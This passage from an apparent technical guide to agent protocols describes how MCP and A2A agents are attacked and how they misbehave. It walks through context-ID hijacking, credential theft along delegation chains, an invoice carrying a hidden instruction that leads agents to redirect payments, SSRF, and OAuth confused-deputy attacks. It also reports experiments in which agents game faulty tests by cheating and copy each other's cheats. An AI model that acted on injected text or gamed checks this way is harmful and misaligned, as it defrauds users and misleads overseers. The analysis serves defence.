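SpellSmith could still help a company that depends on a flawed server and cannot change its code. But anyone who can call the server without going through the protected agent can exploit the flaw. If another department connects its own agent to the archive with the original tool descriptions, `../payroll` will still open the payroll file.

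## How agents delegate work through the Agent2Agent protocol

The purchasing agent has read last month's hinge invoice through MCP and now needs a new order confirmed, which only the supplier's agent can do. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026), a security analysis of A2A, divides such an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination.

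### One order in six stages

In the discovery stage, the purchasing agent fetches the supplier's agent card. Agents usually publish it at a fixed path on their website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, though a developer can also enter the address by hand or find the card in a catalogue. A shortened card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Hinge Works Orders",
  "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for hinges",
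  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "(where to send requests)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": { "(accepted login methods)": {} },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "reorder", "name": "Repeat orders",
      "description": "Confirms price and delivery date",
      "tags": ["hinges", "orders"] }
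  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "eyJhbGci...", "signature": "QFdkNL..." } ]
}
```

The purchasing agent uses the `skills` entry to decide whether this agent is right for the job.

To authenticate, the furniture maker then obtains an access token outside A2A, using one of the login methods on the card. Its agent attaches the token to every request, and the supplier's agent must check it every time. The purchasing agent should also check the supplier's TLS certificate, which proves that a server controls its domain name. Each company then knows whose software it is dealing with, but the supplier doesn't know which employee asked for the hinges. Eon's engineers had to work around this same gap.

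The first message could be as simple as "Please confirm 200 brass hinges at November's price". An MCP call has to name a tool, but an A2A message does not name a skill, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. (AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents.) The supplier's agent therefore has to work out from the text what the customer wants, and so would a gateway set up to allow price enquiries but block cancellations.

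The supplier's agent can answer a simple question straight away. For an order, it opens a task with its own task ID. A context ID groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.

By default, the purchasing agent's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes this default as a likely cause of timeouts. Sending the order again after a timeout can duplicate it, as with an MCP tool call. Every A2A message has an ID that the supplier's agent can use to recognise a repeat, but A2A doesn't require the agent to check it.

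While the task runs, the purchasing agent can ask for its status at intervals (polling) or keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen (streaming). It can also register a web address where the supplier's agent sends updates (push notifications). Push notifications suit an order that takes hours, because the purchasing agent does not have to keep a connection open. The same update may arrive twice, so the purchasing agent should handle duplicates. It must also check that each update concerns a task it expects.

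Sometimes a task has to pause. If the hinges come in two finishes, the supplier's agent can switch the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask which one the customer wants. If the supplier's agent needs a credential or a person's approval, it switches the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains why. The purchasing agent can then ask the employee. If the purchasing agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent.

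A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The result, here an order confirmation, arrives as an artifact, which can contain text, files or structured data. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if the employee wants 50 extra hinges the next day, the purchasing agent starts a new task with the old context ID. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that an agent can use this ID to manage its model's context. The agent can then give the model the earlier conversation so it can interpret a request for "the same finish as before".

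### What opaque execution hides

A2A's designers use the term opaque execution for the principle that a remote agent doesn't have to reveal its reasoning, memory or tools.

Opaque execution makes it practical for companies to connect their agents. The supplier can keep its pricing rules and other customers' orders private. It can also switch to a different model or kit without asking the furniture maker to change anything.

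The disadvantage is that the furniture maker cannot tell whether the supplier's agent used the current price list or kept a copy of a credential. It can still check some results, such as by comparing the price with last month's invoice and counting the hinges when they arrive. But if it asks another company's agent whether a new hinge design can hold a heavy door, it may have to repeat the analysis to check the answer.

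A2A does not supply the contracts, references or inspections that businesses depend on when they buy services from firms whose internal operations they cannot see. The closest it comes to a reference is the agent card, but the remote agent's owner writes it.

### What a signed agent card proves

To sign a card, the publisher puts it in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. The publisher then computes a signature from those bytes with a private key. A client rebuilds the bytes from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the address in the card, the check fails.

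An attacker can get around the signature check by publishing a complete imitation of an agent's card and signing it with a different key. A signature may include a web address where clients can fetch the public key. In the forged card, that address leads to the attacker's key, so the signature passes verification. To detect the forgery, a client has to decide in advance whose keys it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* calls this a trust policy, which also has to cover what happens when a key is no longer valid.

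The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing agent cards optional for publishers, recommends that clients check at least one signature, and lets clients keep a list of trusted keys. In the agent development kit AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks reported. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work. In the other, the card's descriptions contain a prompt injection, which reaches the client's model much as a poisoned tool description does. A client that accepts only cards signed with trusted keys would reject the altered copy, but not a prompt injection that the card's rightful owner wrote and signed.

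A valid signature from a known key therefore proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent has the skills listed or that its owner is honest.

### How A2ABreak searched for gaps in the rules

Lotfi and colleagues studied what an attacker could do without breaking any of A2A's rules. Their attacker has logged in properly and sends only valid messages, whether as a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. They assume that everyone follows every requirement and recommendation in the specification and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any attack that still works exploits a gap in the specification, so an agent can be vulnerable even if its developers followed the specification perfectly.

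The researchers converted the specification into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the states an exchange can be in and the transitions between them. For example, a task moves from "working" to "input required" when the agent asks a question. They used language models to extract 929 statements from the specification, 283 of which described states or transitions. After they merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.

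A model then searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that would violate one of A2A's security goals. Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three authors reviewed the other 16 and found 11 real vulnerabilities, one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevented. The paper therefore reports a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15 distinct candidates).

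The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that the search found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%, apparently because the reviewers judged only the system's own candidates. The score therefore doesn't account for flaws the system missed, and there may well be some. When the researchers tried the mapping method on 14 other protocols, it found 104 of 108 known states but only 210 of 297 known transitions.

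The map helped. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 worked from the specification alone and proposed nine attacks in two runs. All nine failed the same checks, mostly because existing rules prohibited them. A full run of the method cost about $41 in model fees, so the maintainers could afford to repeat it whenever the specification changes.

For three findings, the researchers also built formal models and used Alloy and TLA+ to search them for permitted steps that led to a violation. The tools found a violation in each model, but none after the researchers added their proposed repair. This is good evidence that the repairs work in the models, which depend on the researchers' reading of the specification. The paper reports no attacks on working agents, so it cannot show how many are vulnerable.

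### A conversation without an owner

The first of these three findings concerns context IDs. Suppose the purchasing agent is negotiating with the supplier's agent in a conversation with the context ID `ctx-19`, and has mentioned the highest price the furniture maker would pay. A rival furniture maker, also a customer with a valid login, learns the ID.

1. The rival's agent sends a message with the context ID `ctx-19` and no task ID.
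2. The supplier's agent checks that the two IDs don't contradict each other. There is no task ID, so they don't.
3. It opens a new task for the rival inside the existing conversation.
4. Its model answers with the earlier messages in view, and may reveal the furniture maker's highest price.

The rival can also add false information, such as a claim that the customer now accepts delivery in March, which may affect the furniture maker's later orders.

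The attacker needs to know a valid context ID, which could leak through a log, as an MCP state handle can. A2A also allows servers to accept IDs that clients create, which would be much easier to guess if a client used its order numbers.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is at least ambiguous about whether it permits this attack, and it should be clear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that its access requirements cover only operations on tasks. But the relevant section applies to "tasks and other resources" and requires an authorisation check on every request. A developer could reasonably count a conversation as a resource, in which case a server that lets the rival in breaks the rules. Another developer could easily miss this, because the section never mentions who owns a context, and a different section explicitly lets clients start new tasks in an existing context.

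The proposed fix is for the server to record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it.

### An identity lost between agents

The second finding involves a longer chain. Suppose the supplier's agent, which an attacker controls, uses a haulier's agent to arrange delivery.

1. The employee logs in to the purchasing agent and asks for the hinges.
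2. The purchasing agent contacts the supplier's agent with the company's credentials. The employee's identity goes no further.
3. The supplier's agent delegates the delivery to the haulier's agent.
4. The haulier's agent needs access to the furniture maker's loading bay calendar, so it pauses its task and asks for authorisation.
5. The request passes back through the supplier's agent and the purchasing agent to the employee. A2A has no standard field to show which agent made the request or how many agents have passed it on.

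The request appears to the employee to come from the company's own purchasing agent. The service that issues the calendar credential receives no information about the chain either. The supplier's agent could have invented the request. If the agents pass the credential back along the chain, the supplier's agent can keep a copy and use it after the delivery.

The specification already offers some protection by requiring agents to receive credentials outside the chain unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If credentials pass through the chain, the specification recommends that only the agent that made the request be able to use them. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can tie a credential to that agent if the protocol never identifies it. Theft is easiest when companies send credentials along the chain, but the employee lacks the information to make a good decision whether or not they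 do.

The researchers propose that every authorisation request carry a signed token identifying the original user and each agent in the chain. Credentials would work only for the intended service and agent, so the supplier's agent could not use a copy.

### Skills that nobody has checked

Suppose the furniture maker has designed a new hinge and wants to know how much weight it can hold. Its purchasing agent finds a remote agent whose card advertises "structural testing of metal fittings". The card's signature is valid, so the purchasing agent logs in and sends the confidential drawings. The remote agent cannot test fittings. It copies the drawings, invents results and marks the task as completed. If another agent uses the results to choose a door, the error affects that choice too.

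Every message in this exchange follows A2A's rules. The agent's owner writes the fields that describe a skill (its name, description and tags), and A2A has no standard way to verify them.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party could certify an agent's skill by signing a statement that the agent has it. The client would have to check this statement before sending sensitive work, using the third party's key from its own trusted list. It would have to ignore any key address on the card, since a dishonest agent could otherwise vouch for itself.

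This repair addresses only part of the attack. An independent test may show that an agent can analyse hinges, but the agent could still copy the drawings or return invented results the next day. The researchers acknowledge that such a statement would not cover what an agent does when it runs.

### The other eight findings

The paper lists the other eight vulnerabilities by name, type of harm and section of the specification, but doesn't work through an attack for any of them. The explanations in the table are inferred from those sections.

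| Stage | Vulnerability | What the rules appear to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A client may accept a key from an address that the card's signer chose |
| Execution | Leak after revocation | An open stream may keep sending updates after a client loses access |
| Execution | Gap in artifact integrity | Results can arrive in pieces without sequence numbers or checksums |
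| Execution | Conflicting access | A task may change between an agent's check and its action |
| Execution | Unverified notification address | A client need not prove that it controls the address it registers |
| Interruption | Growing authorisation | A request for authority may exceed what the task needs |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents that delegate in a circle may wait for each other forever |
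| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task may stay open indefinitely |

These weaknesses vary in seriousness. A task that never times out wastes resources, while an authorisation that grows along a chain of delegated tasks could give an agent access to systems it should never reach. Some weaknesses have partial protection. For example, the specification recommends rejecting notification addresses inside private networks, which should prevent an attacker from using the supplier's agent to reach the supplier's internal systems. But a client could still register another company's public address and flood it with updates.

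### The committee's response and later versions

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about the two findings they considered most severe, the conversation without an owner and the lost identity, and proposed fixes. They write that A2A's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on the specification, but they don't say what the committee agreed to change.

No stable version is known to include the repairs. The study examined version 1.0.0. Version 1.0.1 was released in May 2026, and Rijo's article still listed that release as the stable version in November.

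A working draft that AGNTCY quoted in August 2026 tightens the rules on authorisation. Under the draft, an agent must not treat a pause for authorisation as permission for any particular action, or assume that a credential it receives during the pause covers later messages in the same task. These rules are relevant to the finding about growing authorisation, but the draft lets agents, credential issuers or extensions define what an approval covers. The quoted text doesn't address who owns a context or how to identify the agent that made a request.

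Software libraries can add features before the specification does. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that version 1.1.0 of A2A's Java library lets developers control each user's access to tasks, which is particularly useful when several customers share a server. In MuleSoft's agent networks, each broker (an agent that coordinates others) creates its own context and task IDs for the requests it receives, according to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*. This limits where a conversation's ID is used, but the broker still has to check who is using it.

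### Should the protocol or each deployment close the gaps?

The specification lets each agent's developer decide who may access what, because a single access rule would be unsuitable for many companies. For example, one supplier may want all of a customer's employees to share a conversation, while another may want to keep each employee's orders separate.

Lotfi and colleagues counter that treating such protections as implementation details leaves compliant agents open to attack. Their argument is strongest for problems that one company can't solve alone. The furniture maker can put the employee's identity in its message to the supplier, but that doesn't help if the supplier's agent drops the identity or the haulier's agent can't read it. Every agent in the chain has to use the same format, and protocols exist to set shared formats. Agents probably also need shared information about the chain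 to detect circular delegation.

The argument is weaker for conversations without an owner. The supplier can already fix this without customers' help by checking the caller's identity against the context. It can also set time limits on paused tasks and close streams when a customer loses access. A client can keep its own list of trusted keys. Adding these protections to the protocol would still be useful because developers would be less likely to forget them, and a standard test could check for them.

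A protocol can provide a standard place for a third party's statement about an agent's skills, but it can't determine whether the third party is competent or honest, so each client still has to decide whom to believe.

Extensions are a compromise, because developers can add them without waiting for a new version of A2A. AGNTCY proposes one in which the caller states the skill, actions and resources it expects a task to involve. The supplier's agent could then refuse a cancellation request in a conversation that was supposed to be about prices. The statement could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, which is sensible because a dishonest caller could otherwise grant itself new ones. AGNTCY has an interest in the proposal, since it develops software that would use the extension.

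Getting other companies to adopt an extension is difficult. An agent that doesn't support an optional extension normally ignores it and continues without the protection. The supplier can mark the extension as required and reject requests from clients that don't support it, but it would be turning away orders until most of its customers had upgraded.

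## How an attack or a bad habit spreads from agent to agent

Suppose the furniture maker also has a finance agent that stores suppliers' bank details and pays their invoices. The purchasing agent cannot change bank details, but it can send the finance agent tasks through A2A. An attacker gets a forged invoice into the archive, with a hidden instruction for accounts to update the supplier's details from a certain web page before the next order.

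1. The purchasing agent reads the invoice through the archive's MCP server.
2. Its model takes the hidden line for part of the job and sends the finance agent a task: "Please update Hinge Works' details from this page before we reorder."
3. The finance agent receives this from a company agent with valid credentials. It calls an `import_details` tool on another MCP server and supplies the page's address.
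4. That server fetches the page, which contains the attacker's account number, and saves it.

The next payment for hinges goes to the attacker, who never contacted the finance agent. A filter on the finance agent's input would find only an ordinary sentence, because the purchasing agent's model wrote it. The fake error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments worked much the same way inside a single kit.

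### How a message loses its origin

The request passes from MCP to A2A, back to MCP and then to the ordinary web. At each change of protocol, the receiver can check who sent the message but not what led to it.

| Crossing | What the receiver can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Archive server to purchasing agent (MCP) | The server's identity | Who wrote the invoice |
| Purchasing agent to finance agent (A2A) | The purchasing agent's credentials and the task ID | Whether the request began with the employee or an invoice |
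| Finance agent to its server (MCP) | The access token, tool name and values | Which agent asked, and in which A2A task |
| Server to web page (HTTP) | The server's network address and any credentials it sends | Which agent, tool call or person caused the request |

Developers can add some of this themselves. An MCP request can carry extra data in its `_meta` field, and A2A accepts extensions. If every step carries the same identifier, a gateway that records the traffic can reconstruct the chain later.

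What happened inside the purchasing agent's model is the hardest part to reconstruct. The model received the employee's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and ordinary code cannot reliably tell which of them led to the sentence about bank details. The safest label for the task would be "may depend on anything this agent has read".

Willison and Bista's rule would block the change of bank details, because whoever wrote the invoice has no right to make it. But the finance agent cannot apply the rule to an invoice it has never seen. This problem differs from the loss of identity that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A, because the finance agent may know which agent sent the task and still not know where the change originated.

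### Protocol pivoting

Syed (2026), an independent researcher, calls this kind of movement protocol pivoting. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft Syed submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), describes four steps. First, an injected instruction enters an agent's input. The agent then uses an MCP tool to access an internal service. Next, it delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

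The attack can also run the other way. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, describes a scenario where a malicious agent impersonates another over A2A to gain access to MCP tools. It also covers chains in which text from one protocol affects what an agent does in another, as in the hinge example.

The weak point in these scenarios is the assumption that trust is inherited. A2A requires the receiving agent to authorise each request, so it need not accept everything the first agent asks for. The finance agent could accept the purchasing agent's requests to pay approved invoices but reject any request to change bank details. Pivoting works where developers have given all the company's agents the same broad trust, which is tempting because it avoids writing separate rules for each pair.

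Nobody has yet shown how often that happens. Syed's draft calls pivoting "an area for further analysis", and its scanner ran only against test servers built to contain the flaws. The draft also predates the July revision of MCP, so its claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is out of date. Its rule that servers must finish the opening handshake before accepting tool calls is also out of date, because MCP no longer has that handshake.

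### Five fixes for request forgery

The last step of the hinge attack, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chose, is known as server-side request forgery (SSRF) and is much better documented. The server often sits inside a company's network and can reach systems that the attacker cannot. If the hidden line had given the address of an internal payroll system, the finance agent's server might have fetched payroll records instead of a web page.

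A common target on a rented cloud machine is the metadata service, an internal address where the machine collects its credentials. Blocking that address is not enough, because an attacker can use a domain name that leads to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects, or a permitted page that redirects the server elsewhere. Syed recommends checking the actual address when the server connects, repeating the check for every redirect, and having the operating system restrict where the server can connect.

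Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations have fixed flaws of this type that Mohiuddin reported.

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the values it received, but then followed redirects without checking where they led. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, notes that a malicious prompt could supply the path that triggered the redirect. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Its fix guards against domain names that change their destination and adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses.
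- JPMorgan Chase had a server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetched content. One tool accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address.
- Weaviate, a database company, limited the address settings in its Google module to Google's own hosts.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, runs an MCP server for the country's open-data platform, which fetched addresses that came from outside.
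- The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia fixed the same type of flaw in its server.

Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin. Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's own account of the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes. Mohiuddin rates the JPMorgan flaw as medium severity and says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in early October.

### Is the cause structural?

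In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. Mohiuddin sees the five fixes as confirmation.

The opposing view makes the same prediction. *Otto Support*, from the security company Bishop Fox, calls SSRF one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", and *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP, lists it as a traditional web vulnerability. If programmers often forget to check addresses, unrelated teams will make the same mistake in MCP servers. Five cases found by someone looking for this flaw don't show which explanation is right.

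The JPMorgan case looks like an ordinary mistake. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that used the same protocol safely, because it never fetched the caller's address. The bank's developers had also written the right check for the neighbouring tool.

A rate would be better evidence, but the available figures don't settle Mohiuddin's claim. *MCP-38* cites an industry analysis that found SSRF in up to 30% of tested MCP servers. Trend Micro estimated a far lower rate for exploitable flaws of every kind, under 9% of server repositories, probably because it left out flaws that nobody could use. Testing the claim would require a comparison with ordinary web services that fetch addresses, and neither figure comes with a rate for those.

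Still, agents make an old mistake easier to exploit because, as with path traversal, an attacker only has to get text to the model. Syed adds that the host relies on the server to limit what a tool can do, while the server relies on the host to send vetted values, so both may skip the check. MCP clients also fetch some addresses that servers supply during login setup. *MCP-38* points out that a malicious server can use these addresses to direct the client to internal systems.

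Google and JPMorgan could fix their servers without any change to MCP, which suggests that the fault lay in the servers' input checking and not in the protocol. Input checking is easy to get wrong, though. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes an MCP server for open-data catalogues whose developers blocked numeric internet addresses after an earlier report, but someone found a way around the filter. The loss of origin is closer to a structural problem, because the finance agent's developers cannot restore information that the purchasing agent never sent. The five fixes are not evidence about that problem, since an attacker could exploit such flaws without A2A.

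### Protocols that make different assumptions

The more protocols a company combines, the more connections between them it has to secure. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* compares MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP, identifies twelve protocol-level risks, and rates them by likelihood and impact. The four protocols make different assumptions about trust. A2A relies on established login standards, and ANP relies on decentralised identifiers. Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and has no explicit model of an attacker.

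Suppose the supplier's agent accepts Agora requests from anyone and passes them on through A2A with its own login. Because the trust assumptions don't match, the next agent receives a stranger's unchecked request as an authenticated one from a known business partner.

A downgrade attack pushes two parties into using a weaker protocol or version than the strongest one they both support. ANP lets agents negotiate which protocol to use, and Agora lets them negotiate their own message formats. An attacker who can influence the negotiation might claim to support only the weakest option. The attack on MCP's routing headers that labels a request with an old version number works the same way. An agent can defend itself by refusing anything below a set minimum, but it will lose some partners.

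In a relay attack, someone forwards a genuine message to a recipient it was not meant for. If the purchasing agent signs "please send the current price list", a dishonest supplier could forward that request, with its valid signature, to a rival and receive the rival's prices. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the intended recipient as well as the text, and the agent that receives the message has to check that it is the intended recipient.

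The comparison is a threat analysis, and its ratings are the researchers' judgements about the designs. They do not measure how often anyone could carry out these attacks on a working system. The paper includes one case study, limited to MCP, that measures how often a host connected to several servers runs a tool from the wrong one.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour when nobody is trying to trick them. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

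Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. A program flagged suspected cheats, and a language model confirmed them without being told which condition each agent was in.

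Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

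Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may have tempted more agents than others. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
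|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result is not a reliable ranking of companies.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or just because it gives them code that passes. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission explains some of the copying. But 68% is still high, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows other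 agents how to cheat if they can read it.

#### The networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

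These results come from a single programming problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 44% figure is also weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because agents with cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways, such as how many rounds they had been through. They had also seen honest neighbours fail, and in a separate experiment where no neighbours had cheated, seeing such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

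Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The habit mostly ended with the conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

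#### How a habit differs from an attack

The code that agents copied in Vaid's experiments came from an agent on the same team. Unlike a prompt injection, it contained no instruction and served no attacker, so a scanner for injected commands would find nothing, and checking the teammate's identity would not help. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents report a problem before the code is accepted and reverse the acceptance afterwards.

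The furniture maker could have a similar problem if one purchasing agent split a large order in two to stay below the limit for a manager's approval. The shared log would mark both orders "approved", and other agents might copy the method. We don't know whether they would, because Vaid tested only programming tasks, and the agents shared files instead of working through A2A. An attacker could also plant one successful example for other agents to copy.

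### How risk grows with the number of inputs

Suppose one invoice in 200 contains an attack, and one attack in five succeeds. A given invoice then compromises the purchasing agent with probability q = 1/200 × 1/5 = 0.001. It does no harm with probability 1 − q. If n invoices are independent of each other, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one compromises the agent is

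1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that rarely works on any one input can become likely to succeed against an agent that reads many inputs. If each invoice has an independent 0.1% chance of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, for 100 invoices and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, for 1,000.

The formula assumes that the outcomes of different inputs are independent, which is often false for connected agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each read one document, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent is compromised, but less than a 0.4% chance that five or more are. Now suppose all the agents use the same model and read the same page from the same server. In the extreme case where they all respond identically, there is a 0.1% chance of any compromise, but it would affect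 all 1,000 agents. The average number of compromised agents is one in both cases, but a compromise of all 1,000 is much harder to recover from.

Real systems fall between these extremes, since copies of a model can respond differently to the same text. Copying between agents also breaks the assumption, because one agent's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail. An attacker can also test wordings on a public model in advance, which raises q for every agent that uses it.

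Running the finance and purchasing agents on different models would help only against text that misleads one model and not the other. A rule in ordinary code could hold every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, and that rule would not depend on either model.

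## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

In the forged invoice attack, the finance agent changed a supplier's bank details because the request came from the purchasing agent, whose credentials were valid. A credential proves only part of what the receiver needs to know. For the hinge order, the receiver needs to answer four separate questions.

| Question | Answer | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
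| Which software is calling? | The purchasing agent | A client ID, or a key that only this agent holds |
| Who operates it? | The furniture maker | A registration, or control of a web domain |
| For whom does it act? | The employee | The employee's login and consent |
| Did the employee authorise this action? | Only if the order matches the request | Often none |

A valid access token can be enough to answer the first three questions but not the last, because a token usually grants a permission that covers many actions, such as "place orders". Suppose a hidden line in an invoice leads the agent to order 2,000 hinges instead of 200. The agent sends the same token either way, and the ordering server has no record of the number the employee asked for.

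Ordinary software has less of this problem, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A click on an "order" button clearly records what the user wanted, but an agent has to work out the user's intent from free text, documents or even a voice message.

### Logging in to the invoice archive

MCP builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorisation server logs the user in, asks for consent and gives the program an access token. If the invoice archive requires a login, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out these steps:

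1. The client asks for an invoice without a token. The archive refuses and replies with the address of a metadata file. It can also name the permission to request, called a scope, such as `invoices:read`.
2. The file lists the authorisation server that the archive trusts. The client fetches that server's own metadata and records its name, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server.
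4. The client invents a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorisation server. The link includes a hash of the secret, the scope and the archive's address.
5. The employee logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, ideally, the issuer's name.
6. The client compares that name with the one it recorded, then exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
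7. The client sends the token with every request. The archive checks that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for the archive.

The random secret is part of a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

The issuer check in step 6 prevents a mix-up attack. A client deals with many authorisation servers, and a malicious server may trick it into handing over a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the attacker the secret along with the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that the check works only if the honest server includes its name, which the July 2026 rules recommend but do not require.

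For step 3, an administrator can register the client in advance, but this is impractical when thousands of clients may connect to thousands of servers. With dynamic registration, a client registers itself and immediately receives an ID. Anyone can do this under any name, so South warns that it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable owner.

MCP's preferred way to identify clients is now the client metadata document. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and the addresses to which an authorisation server may send authorisation codes. To pose as a web-based client, an attacker would need to control that address. Desktop clients are easier to imitate because they receive the code at an address on the user's computer. A malicious program on that computer can present the real client's ID and collect the code itself, while the user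 sees the real client's name on the consent page. The specification recommends an extra warning for such addresses, but a genuine desktop client would also trigger it.

### A confused deputy between two logins

Many MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. Suppose the furniture maker's agent reaches an online accounting service through such a proxy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that requires four conditions: the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the accounting service for all its users, the proxy lets clients register themselves, the accounting service remembers a user's consent in a browser cookie, and the proxy does not ask the user to approve each new client.

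1. The employee connects the purchasing agent and approves the proxy on the accounting service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in the employee's browser.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
4. The employee clicks. The accounting service recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
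5. The accounting service sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token to the employee's account.
6. The proxy creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the employee's account through the proxy.

The proxy is the confused deputy here. PKCE offers no protection, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret.

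To prevent the attack, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the accounting service. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address. The proxy must also reject any return address that differs from the registered one, even slightly.

MCP forbids a proxy from simply forwarding the client's token to the accounting service. For forwarding to work, both services would have to accept the same token. Any server that received the token could then use it elsewhere, so a malicious currency converter could read the company's accounts. The accounting service might also log the proxy's requests under the wrong program. An MCP server must therefore reject tokens that weren't issued for it and obtain a separate token for each service it calls. South notes that MCP did not fully standardise how a server gets these tokens, so developers often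 wrote their own method.

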